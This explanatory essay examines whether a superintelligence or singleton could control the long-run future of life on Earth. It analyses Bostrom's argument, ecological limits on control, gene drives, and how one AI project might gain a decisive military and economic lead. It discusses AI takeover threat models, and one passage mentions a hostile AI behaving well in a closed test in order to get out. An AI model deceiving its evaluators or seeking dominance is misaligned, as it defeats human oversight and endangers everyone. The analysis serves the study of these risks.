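# Could a superintelligence shape the future of all life on Earth? What control over a civilisation's course would require

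## The claim and the argument behind it

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that a capable enough AI system could determine how life on Earth turns out over the very long run. A government, company or person in control of such a system might do the same. The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher long based at Oxford, and much of the later debate about AI risk starts from it. The idea is hard to judge as a whole because it combines claims about power, prediction and how long things last, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

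### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses roughly this definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses a less demanding one, in which AGI only has to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

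A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of AI systems acting together, that is far better than the best humans in almost every field. Bostrom (2003) gave a similar definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He excluded corporations and the scientific community because he thought they were too loosely integrated to count as intellects. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

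An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by AI that does AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would design better machines, since designing machines is intellectual work, and those would design better ones again. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. The effect on total research would be sudden rather than gradual. Suppose AI does 1 unit of research for every 100 that people do, and AI's output grows tenfold each year while people's stays flat. The total rises from 101 units to 110 in the first year, an increase of 9%. It reaches 200 in the second year, up 82%, and 1,100 in the third, five and a half times the year before.

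No known AI system is a superintelligence in this sense, though the gap has shrunk. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks models can complete by how long those tasks take people. On its original chart, that length doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on public models. The update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same article reports that models' judgment lags, as METR's staff found nothing useful among the evaluations that models designed for them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress at the AI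 company Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, and that METR thinks AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Naam disagrees in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, citing data from OpenAI and Google in which AI does much worse at messy real work than on benchmarks.

### Where the claim comes from

People who cite this claim usually have in mind a sentence in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that sums up three steps. The first superintelligence might obtain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. It might have almost any final goal, because intelligence and goals can vary independently, a view Bostrom had defended as the "orthogonality thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reasons to gather resources without limit, since resources help with nearly everything.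 Bostrom concluded that the first superintelligence "may shape the future of Earth-originating life" and that the outcome could easily be human extinction.

Only the first of those steps bears on whether one agent could settle the future, since the other two concern what it would want. One page earlier, Bostrom had written of Earth-originating *intelligent* life, but the sentence itself omits "intelligent". The omission matters because a system could run every human institution while leaving beetles and plankton unaffected. When the legal scholar John Danaher quoted the passage in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, he inserted "have the power" in square brackets after "may", which distinguishes having the power to shape something from using it.

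Eleven years before the book, Bostrom made a bolder claim, that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be unrivalled, able to bring about almost any possible outcome and to thwart anyone who tried to stop it. He gave two grounds, its superior planning and the technologies it could develop. He expected these technologies to include weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely, self-reproducing space probes and fine-grained control of human mood and motivation. These are decent reasons to think a superintelligence would be powerful, but weaker reasons to think a powerful agent gets the outcome it chose. Bostrom added that it would be better than humans at working out which policies lead to which results, but on problems where humans do very badly, it could do better than them and still do badly.

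The book's comparison with gorillas has the same limit. Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that human fate would come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The comparison illustrates dependence well, but the gorillas' present condition is mostly a by-product of farming, logging and hunting rather than something humans chose. Humans have had enormous influence on what happens to gorillas but not much control, which would mean reliably bringing about a result they had chosen.

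In this debate, "the future" refers to large-scale outcomes rather than every future event. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) notes that the term strictly includes what a person will have for breakfast next Thursday, and that the future becomes a subject for study only when such details are left out. The remaining questions include whether and when Earth-originating life dies out, whether it spreads through the galaxy, and whether machine intelligence overtakes biological intelligence. A long-run course described by features of that size is a trajectory. Limiting the claim to trajectories makes it much easier to defend, because an agent could settle a trajectory without knowing the details of people's daily lives.

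### The singleton

Bostrom calls the position that such an agent would occupy a "singleton", a term he took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. His 2005 essay *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

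The definition leaves open who or what fills the position. A democratic world republic would qualify, even if its citizens disagreed about everything, so long as one procedure at the top had final authority everywhere and nobody could overthrow it. A world dictatorship would also qualify, with one person holding that authority. A superintelligent machine would be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. It could interfere little in people's lives. Bostrom imagines one that people hardly detect, which enforces only a few background conditions, such as security.

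On Bostrom's broad use of "agency", a moral code and its followers can together be a singleton, although no one is in charge. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it and can check on each other, outsiders do better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone has adopted it. The code and its followers are then a singleton if the code prescribes enough to make the whole of world society act towards common goals. A government of the whole Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every party would rather avoid.

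So a singleton need not have everything the claim about the future requires. The power to prevent threats is dominance, and control over taxation and territory is a fairly modest start on steering a civilisation. But the definition doesn't require a singleton to see far ahead or to keep the same aims for long. A democratic singleton could change its aims at every election and still be a singleton.

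### Five premises

Bostrom does not lay the argument out as a numbered list. Put together from his writings and those of his critics, it needs at least these premises:

1. Dominance: one agent gains power that no rival can check.
2. Steering: that agent can move the living world towards outcomes it chooses.
3. Foresight: it can foresee enough to do so.
4. Persistence: its aims stay the same for as long as the outcome takes.
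5. No disruption: nothing else overturns the arrangement.

If all five hold, one agent could deliberately determine the course of life on Earth. The agent might be an AI system, people who command one, or an institution that AI systems run.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true, so it can be doubtful even when each premise is likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all five are true is 33%. At 90% each it is 59%, and at 50% each about 3%. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the premises do depend on one another. For example, an agent without rivals faces fewer people who could overturn it, so assuming dominance should raise the estimated probability of "no disruption".

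Bostrom thinks that control of the future depends surprisingly little on intelligence. *Superintelligence* describes a "wise singleton" that is patient, careful about threats to its survival, internally coordinated and without opponents. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, he holds that a wise singleton with no more than human intelligence could in time take over much of the accessible universe. If he is right, having no opponents and staying patient for long enough matter more than superhuman intelligence. However, taking over matter and energy differs from bringing a biosphere to a chosen state, and his claim concerns only the first.

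Each premise does separate work, which shows when one of them goes missing.

Without dominance, several powerful agents share the world and get in each other's way. Any of them may have great influence, but the outcome is a bargain or the result of a contest, and possibly something that none of them wanted. Their goals may also be less likely to persist. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, argues in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015) that the winners of a struggle between powerful AI systems would probably be those that built the strongest successors they could, without caring whether the successors kept the same goals. An agent that insists on preserving its goals has fewer successor designs to choose from.

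An agent with dominance but no ability to steer could win every fight and still not get what it was fighting for. It could forbid, seize and destroy. It could even cause extinction, which is a long-run outcome and requires no fine control, but that would support only the weaker claim that a superintelligence could ruin the future. Steering also requires that more than one long-run future is possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list some rival views on which this is false: humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years, Darwinian pressure drives all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection leads everyone to the same higher goal. If any of these is true, it hardly matters in the long run who rules. They themselves think that important features of the future are still open, and the argument holds only if they are right.

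A powerful agent that couldn't foresee the distant results of its actions could still keep some control by watching what happened and correcting course, at least where its mistakes were reversible. Bostrom treats predictability as a matter of degree that differs from one aspect of the future to another, so if the foresight premise held only weakly, an agent might control a few broad features of the future and little else.

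Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent's top goal would tend to persist. An agent whose top goal is X will not choose to want Y instead, because the change would make X less likely. The argument is sound, but it covers only deliberate change by agents with a clearly identified top goal (he doubts that humans have one). Unintended change, or value drift, can still happen to an agent that would have refused it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that if AGI held its values as people seem to, spread over many heuristics and intuitions, new experiences might occasionally shift them. A ruler whose aims drifted would control each century as it came, but after enough centuries life would be in a state that no earlier version of the ruler had wanted.

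The final assumption is that nothing overturns the arrangement. Without it, the agent has control for a while and then loses it. How much this weakens the argument depends on what the agent did in the meantime, since a species it wiped out stays extinct. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant, well-prepared institution built on AGI could survive natural disasters and suppress human challengers, which leaves alien civilisations and the eventual end of usable resources as the main limits.

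### Possible, likely, good

People who say that a superintelligence could shape the future may mean that this is possible, likely, or desirable. People regularly use arguments for one of these claims to support another.

The five premises support a claim about what is possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extremely stable institutions feasible, and they say they are mostly not estimating whether anyone will build one. Their probabilities are also about feasibility. They put at least 20% on a trillion-year stable society being possible at all, which is different from the chance of getting one.

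To show that a superintelligence is likely to shape the future of all life on Earth, the argument needs further premises. Someone has to build such a system, it or its owners have to want that kind of control, and other people have to fail to prevent it. In 2005 Bostrom gave his opinion that Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not end up forming a singleton. He based it partly on the long progression from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and partly on technologies such as better surveillance. But his opinion covers every kind of singleton, including a moral code, so it gives little indication of the odds of rule by a machine.

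Goertzel complains that writers in this tradition prove that a terrible outcome is possible and then talk as if they had shown it to be probable. He is criticising the prediction that AI will wipe out humanity, but his complaint also applies to predictions of AI dominance. He adds that the AI systems people build will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people design and teach them. That seems right, and it weakens any inference from what most possible minds would be like to what the first superintelligence will be like, though it does not show that designed minds will be safe or weak.

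Danaher finds a related problem in how the debate handles evidence. Critics propose testing an AI system in a closed environment before release. Bostrom replies that a hostile system would behave well in the test in order to get out. Danaher compares this reply to the argument of some religious philosophers that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence that it is pointless, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Both arguments protect a possibility from contrary evidence without making it more probable, and Danaher asks for clearer standards on whether a writer is claiming that something is possible or that it is probable.

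Whether control by one agent would be good is a separate question. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and prevent a destructive race to colonise space. A bad one would ruin the whole civilisation, with no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or give its subjects an example to follow. Successful alignment would not guarantee a good outcome, since a perfectly obedient system might obey a very small group. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by the humans who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. The methods for making an institution last also work largely regardless of its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that keeping a society permanently open to democratic voting or moral reflection might take some of the same procedures as permanently fixing one set of values.

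## Influence over living things, and control of them

Humans have a great deal of influence over gorillas but little control over them, and the same distinction applies to any agent. An agent has influence if things would go differently without it, whether or not it chose the difference. It has control only if it picks an outcome in advance and that outcome follows reliably over a range of circumstances, including unfavourable ones. A different choice must also lead to a different result, since a person who wanted rain and got it did not control the weather.

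Control also depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between. Someone whose only tool is a box of matches can decide whether a dry forest burns, and to that extent controls it, but can't decide which trees will grow there in a century. So control over a forest, or a planet, is always control over particular features of it. The strength of the claim that a superintelligence could control the future of life therefore depends on which features of that future it could set.

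### Influence that nobody chose

Cyanobacteria are microbes that photosynthesise, using sunlight to split water and releasing oxygen as waste. Around 2.4 billion years ago, that oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere, which had contained almost none. It poisoned many of the microbes of the time, whose relatives survive mainly in airless places such as deep mud and animal guts. It also made possible the bodies of animals, which need a lot of energy, and the ozone layer, which protects life on land from ultraviolet light. Cyanobacteria produced the conditions under which nearly everything has lived since, without aiming to do so.

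Humans are a harder case because they make plans. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated the mass of every major group of living things from hundreds of studies, counting only carbon so that differences in water content would not matter. Its estimates were about 0.06 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. People therefore make up about 36% of the world's mammals by mass, livestock 60% and wild mammals 4%. Newer figures in Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) are nearly the same, at 36% for people, 59% for livestock and pets, and 5% for wild mammals.

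Much of this change is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and their animals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million, according to the team's institution, the Weizmann Institute of Science. Estimates for prehistory are much less certain. Bar-On and colleagues calculate that the total mass of mammals has quadrupled since before the great extinctions of large animals, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that readers have largely ignored the uncertainty in the prehistoric figure, which comes from a 2008 estimate.

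Farmers chose to keep cattle and whalers chose to kill whales, but nobody chose the combined result. No government set out to reduce wild mammals to a twentieth of the mammal total, and whalers did not want to run out of whales. When countries did set goals in advance, they mostly missed them. In 2022 they agreed on 23 targets for protecting nature by 2030, and a review found the world off track to meet them, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

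This is good evidence that humanity as a whole does not control the biosphere, but weaker evidence about what a single agent could do. Countries miss such targets partly because they disagree and won't pay, and a singleton would not have that problem. Sometimes ending a harmful activity is enough for wildlife to start recovering. The mass of marine mammals is still about 70% below its 1850s level, but Greenspoon and colleagues find a moderate increase in recent decades, after most countries gave up commercial whaling.

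### What "all life" includes

Mammals, including people, make up about 0.03% of the carbon in living things on Earth. Bar-On and colleagues estimate the total at about 550 gigatonnes, with 450 in plants, 70 in bacteria and 2 in animals. An agent could therefore dominate all vertebrates and leave most life, measured by carbon, much as it was.

The table gives their estimates, some calculated from the shares they report, beside a rough judgement of what a very powerful agent could do to each group.

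| Living things | Carbon (gigatonnes) | What an agent could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.06 | Destroy, protect or redesign |
| Livestock | 0.1 | Destroy, protect or redesign |
| Wild animals | just under 2 | Destroy many species, protect habitats, redesign a few species |
| Plants | 450 | Clear or protect large areas, redesign crops |
| Ocean microbes | about 4 | Disturb, by changing the water's heat and chemistry |
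| Microbes deep underground | about 80 | Very little, short of breaking up the crust |

Livestock are the nearest thing to a controlled part of the biosphere. Farmers decide how many animals live, what they eat, which of them breed and when they die, and breeders have reshaped their bodies. They do this by taking the animals out of the ecosystem and providing fences, feed and medicine in its place, which would be hard to do for a rainforest. Humans have cleared far more plant life than they cultivate. Human activity has roughly halved the mass of plants since civilisation began, and the crops that people select and sow make up about 2% of what remains.

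Ocean microbes would be difficult to direct because they reproduce fast. An agent could warm or acidify the water, but competition among the microbes would then decide which flourished. Microbes deep underground are mostly out of reach. About 90% of bacterial mass lies in aquifers and beneath the sea floor, where some populations take thousands of years to replace themselves. Bar-On and colleagues warn that their estimate of bacterial mass could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but even a tenth of it would outweigh all animals. Human extinction or a nuclear war would hardly affect the deep microbes.

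Taken literally, the claim about all life is therefore false for any agent that could not engineer the planet itself. A narrower claim, covering people, domesticated species and the larger wild plants and animals, is easier to defend and is probably what most people mean.

### Destroying and directing

Destroying an ecosystem takes far less knowledge than directing one, because there are many ways to ruin it and few ways to keep it as somebody chose. Suppose a managed landscape stays as its manager wants only while 20 separate conditions hold, such as enough pollinators, the right soil chemistry and no new disease. If the manager has an independent 95% chance of maintaining each condition, the chance of maintaining all 20 is about 36%. Someone trying to thwart the manager only has to break one. Real ecosystems are more resilient than this, because when one pollinator disappears another often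 takes over, but the ecosystem that survives may not be the one the manager chose.

History fits the argument. Roughly half of all large land mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. The people involved relied on stone tools and fire for most of that time and had no theory of ecology.

The asymmetry between destroying life and directing it holds when the destroyer doesn't care what else dies. Removing one species while leaving everything around it intact is a kind of directing, and it can be very hard. Ending smallpox took a vaccine and a worldwide campaign that tracked the virus from village to village, and people have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries.

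### Biosphere 2

The best-known attempt to direct a whole ecosystem was Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of glass, steel and concrete in the Arizona desert. It covered 1.27 hectares, cost about $200 million, and contained a small rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, and a farm. The designers chose the several thousand species that went in, and instruments monitored the air. On 26 September 1991 eight people went inside for two years. They were meant to live on the food, water and air that the system recycled, with only energy and information coming in from outside.

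Oxygen started at 20.9% of the air, the same as outdoors. After sixteen months it had fallen to about 14.5%, which is like living at an altitude of around 4,000 metres. In January 1993, with some of the crew struggling, the managers began pumping in oxygen.

The cause was difficult to find. The builders had given the farm very rich soil so that it would stay fertile for years, and microbes used up oxygen as they broke down the organic matter. This process releases about as much carbon dioxide as it consumes oxygen, so carbon dioxide should have reached a dangerous level of more than 6% of the air, but it stayed below 0.5%. The geochemist Jeffrey Severinghaus and colleagues found that the building's concrete had absorbed the missing gas and formed calcium carbonate, which trapped the oxygen where plants could not get at it.

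Reviewing the project in 1996, the scientists Joel Cohen and David Tilman reported that 19 of the 25 vertebrate species had also died out, along with all the pollinators, while ants and cockroaches thrived. Although the builders had picked the species, sealed the doors and faced no opponent, they did not get the ecosystem they had planned.

Biosphere 2 is weak evidence about a planet, because it held very little air for its amount of soil, and an imbalance that would take ages to matter outdoors became an emergency within months. The oxygen problem was also fixable. Workers sealed the concrete before a second crew went in for six months in 1994, and that crew needed no extra oxygen. The builders had not foreseen the problem, but they were able to correct it after seeing what happened. A superintelligence might have anticipated the effect of the concrete, but it would have needed to know about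 much more than living things, because an expert on every species inside could still have missed it.

Destroying the life inside would have been simple by comparison. The building relied on powered cooling, and if it had been left off for long enough in an Arizona summer, the heat would have killed most of what lived there.

### The caged mosquitoes

Biologists have come much closer to control when they have aimed at one trait in one species. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. In the version that uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the DNA includes instructions for an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at one spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, so almost every sperm or egg carries it. Suppose 100 carriers mate with ordinary partners and each pair leaves two surviving young.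 The next generation would have nearly 200 carriers, instead of about 100 under normal inheritance. A trait can spread this way even if it harms the animals that have it.

Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, tried this on *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. They aimed the drive at part of a gene called *doublesex* that the insects need to develop as females. Females with two disrupted copies grew partly male bodies, could not feed on blood and laid no eggs. Males stayed fertile and passed the drive to about 96% of their offspring.

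The team stocked two cages, each with 300 ordinary female mosquitoes, 150 ordinary males and 150 males with one copy of the drive, so one in eight copies of the gene contained the drive at the start. In every generation they counted all the eggs and picked 650 at random to produce the next. In both cages the share of mosquitoes with the drive rose from 25% to about 69% within three generations. In one cage, every mosquito had the drive by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share stayed at 65% to 70% for several generations before it reached 100% in generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs.

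This result meets most of the requirements for control. The researchers chose the outcome in advance and achieved it in both cages, though they could not have said which would collapse first. Their mathematical model had predicted that the drive would take over in 9 to 13 generations. It took over faster in one cage, but both results fell within the range of the model's random simulations. An agent can evidently control a population's final state without controlling how it gets there. Collapse is also unusually easy to maintain, because a population that has died out can't recover by evolving.

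The range of circumstances was narrow, however. *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* describes an earlier drive, aimed at a different fertility gene, that spread at first and then declined as resistant versions of the gene appeared and natural selection favoured them. Kyrou and colleagues chose *doublesex* because the stretch they targeted hardly varies, which suggests that mutations there usually ruin the gene. They found a single rare variant among 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries, and the enzyme could cut that one too in a test tube. They still decline to call the drive resistance-proof, because resistance would have more chances to evolve in a larger population over a longer time.

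In later trials, the same approach wiped out mosquito populations within a year in large indoor cages that allowed more natural feeding and mating, and no resistance emerged, according to *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*. In December 2025 researchers reported that a second design, which also skews offspring towards males, had eliminated caged populations, according to News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations*.

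Nobody has yet released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild. Target Malaria, the research consortium behind much of this work, hopes to run field trials by 2030 in an African country where malaria is endemic. Burkina Faso suspended the consortium's activities in August 2025 and later ended the project there, citing biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty, according to the UA.News article *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*.

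Releasing the mosquitoes would give up some of the control that the cages allowed. Nobody could recall the altered genes, and they might well cross borders, as Dialogue Earth's *Uganda weighs a radical malaria fix* points out. Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos* asks what would happen if they reached countries that had never consented, or if the mosquitoes that filled the empty niche still bit people but didn't carry malaria. The people who released the drive would still influence what happened, but they would have few ways to change its course.

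Some advocates expect far more from these tools. Slides on HedWeb, a site devoted to abolishing suffering through biotechnology, predict that AI will soon be able to monitor and micro-manage every cubic metre of the planet, and that people will redesign the biosphere to be blissful. Constant monitoring would help an agent correct mistakes early. But gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, which rules out bacteria, and they take generations to spread. Twelve generations of elephants take about 300 years, and a superintelligence could not shorten that by much. It could greatly speed up the design work, but insects alone include around a million described species, each of which would need its own design and tests, and the altered species would still have to live with one another.

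### Replacing life on Earth

A powerful enough agent might replace existing life rather than manage it. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, consider whether that would be right. They imagine a genie that grants one wish and can do anything physics allows, such as taking planets apart, but can't do its own moral reasoning, so whoever makes the wish has to decide what counts as good.

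Evolution shaped living things to reproduce, so some other arrangement of their atoms would probably contain more of whatever the wisher values, such as happiness. A genie told to maximise happiness might therefore replace people with something happier. Baum and Owe ask whether anyone should accept this exchange if every human died but the replacement were superior in every morally relevant way. They then ask the same about replacing all life on Earth.

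They find strong intuitions on both sides and propose a compromise. Earth and its surroundings would remain a reserve for humans and other Earth life, and the genie would optimise the rest of the reachable universe. They argue that either side would give up very little. The Sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, which is one of at least 100 billion galaxies, so setting aside the whole Solar System would leave almost everything to the optimisers. Bostrom suggested something similar in *Superintelligence*, with the entire Milky Way as the reserve. The compromise is also a hedge, because Earth would still be there if the genie misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the cosmos with worthless smiley faces.

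The proposal matters for non-human life because it doesn't treat the rest of nature as raw material once people are safe. A rule that protected only humans would allow an optimiser to convert every forest and reef that people could do without. Baum and Owe reject favouring a species simply for being that species. This gives whales and beetles a claim to protection, but it also removes the simplest reason for refusing replacement, that those who would die are our own kind. They admit that they can't definitively refute someone who wants to optimise Earth as well. They also leave open what should happen inside the reserve, so a preserved Earth might contain factory farms or none. Other species could not take part in the decision, so at best someone would speak for them.

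An agent would need less knowledge to carry out Baum and Owe's proposal than to redesign the biosphere, since preserving Earth mostly means leaving it alone. But it would need to be very reliable, because it would have to hold the boundary around Earth for as long as the optimising continued, against its own expansion as well as anyone else's. Baum and Owe acknowledge in a footnote that if the boundary failed, the value on Earth could be destroyed too. An optimiser that took the planet apart for materials would kill even the microbes deep in the crust.

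## How one system could come to have no rival

To guard a boundary around Earth, or carry out any other plan on that scale, an agent would need a position nobody else could challenge. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is such a position, based on a lead in technology and other resources. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives admittedly speculative examples of what a project with superintelligence might do with such a lead: automate at least 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.

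A project could have this advantage and decline to use it. It might give power back by releasing its models' weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computers needs to run a trained AI system. A singleton would follow only if the project kept its position. The advantage is also relative, so a system far more intelligent than any human would not have it if several others were equally capable.

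### From better AI to military power

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual account of how a lead would grow. The leader pulls away from its competitors in an intelligence explosion, then applies its systems to weapons and production. Possible results include cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, coordinated drone swarms, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagines robot factories making thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

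Factories matter as much as designs, because an interceptor has to be built before it can stop anything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster technological progress to set off explosive industrial growth. Factories today need workers, who take about twenty years to raise and educate, but robots that could build more robots would remove that limit. If each robot factory took a year to build another, along with the mines and power stations it needs, one factory would become about 1,000 in ten years. If AI cut the copying time to a month, that growth would take ten months.

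Between 1945 and 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme, and its four-year lead did not make it dominant. This was partly because production was slow, with only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and partly because the American government did not want another war. A lead in AI could be more useful, since AI could speed up production as well as design the weapon, but whoever held the lead would still have to be willing to use it.

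### What a six-month lead is worth

How much an early lead matters depends on how capabilities grow. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one six months ahead, and a single number can measure what their systems can do. The figures that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a fixed lead in time gives a fixed ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. With a six-month lead, the leader is always ahead by a factor of 1.4 if capability doubles every year, and by a factor of 3.2 if it doubles every 3.6 months. According to the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, exponentially compounding progress would make any gap grow. The absolute difference would grow, but the follower would always have the same fraction of the leader's capability.

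Accelerating growth is different because a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in capability. A standard formula sets capability at 1/(T−t), where t is the present date, T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, and time is measured in months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability doubles between twelve and six months before T, again by three months before, and again by six weeks before. If the follower is six months behind, then when the leader is six months from T, their capabilities are 1/12 and 1/6, and the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. One month before T, the leader is at 1 and the follower at 1/7, a factor of 7. One week before T, the factor is about 27.

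Growth can also slow down. If capability rises by the same amount each year, a six-month lead matters less and less.

| How capability grows | Leader's advantage | The same lead later |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed amount each year | 1.33 after two years | 1.05 after ten years |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| As 1/(T−t) | 2, six months before T | 7, one month before T |

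Capability can't become infinite, so growth of the last kind must level off before T. The later it does, the larger the leader's greatest advantage. Suppose growth stops one month before T. The leader is then seven times as capable as the follower, but the follower reaches the same ceiling six months later. The leader then loses its advantage unless it has used those six months to stop the follower or to build up something else the follower can't match.

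The two projects may also grow at different rates. If the leader doubles its capability every 3.6 months and a rival that started level doubles every 7.2, the leader is ahead by a factor of 3.2 after one year, 10 after two and 32 after three. In that case a project could get far ahead of every rival even if its growth never sped up, provided its methods did not spread.

METR's measurements suggest that growth has accelerated so far, but less than the formula describes. In early 2025, METR estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Under 1/(T−t), a seven-month doubling would be followed by doublings of 3.5 months, 1.75 months and so on, and the whole infinite series would have ended within fourteen months, before November 2026.

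The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The length of a software task is also very different from military strength, so a factor of 3.2 on METR's scale is by itself weak evidence about who would win a war.

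### Private breakthroughs or shared progress

In a 2008 debate, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether a rival could keep pace with the leading AI project. Yudkowsky argued that one project, perhaps a small one, could build an AI that improved itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world before anyone could copy it.

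One of his reasons came from evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times the size, yet humans built cities and went to the Moon. A fairly small change in a mind's design might therefore bring an enormous change in what it can do. He also pointed to the first nuclear reactor. Its builders added material with little effect until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. The reaction then grew by itself, doubling every couple of minutes.

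Hanson thought that most of what makes a mind capable is a huge stock of particular knowledge and tools, which many teams build up in small pieces. A project that tried to invent all of it alone would fall behind those that bought, copied and traded. He has suggested that a future economy might double in size every few weeks or months, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together, as it did after the spread of farming and industry. Britain gained a great deal of power by industrialising first, but other countries copied the machines.

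Much of the disagreement is about whether important advances are a few general ideas that one team can keep to itself, or thousands of separate improvements. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself, and within three days surpassed the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple general method could replace a lot of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go is one narrow task, and that a system able to run an economy would need a great many tools.

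The spread of language models so far favours Hanson's view. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open model (one with downloadable weights). On 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, those lags correspond to capability gaps of about 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold.

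Most other estimates are a little larger. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a gap of 4.4 months, citing Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, which promotes open models. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably a better guide to ability, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. At the current doubling time, a gap of eight to ten months would mean a factor of about 5 to 7.

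A developer can be fewer months behind the leader and still be further behind in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. But progress also sped up. On these figures, the capability gap grew from a factor of 2.2, with an eight-month lag and capability doubling every seven months, to a factor of 2.9, with a lag of five and a half months and capability doubling every 3.6 months.

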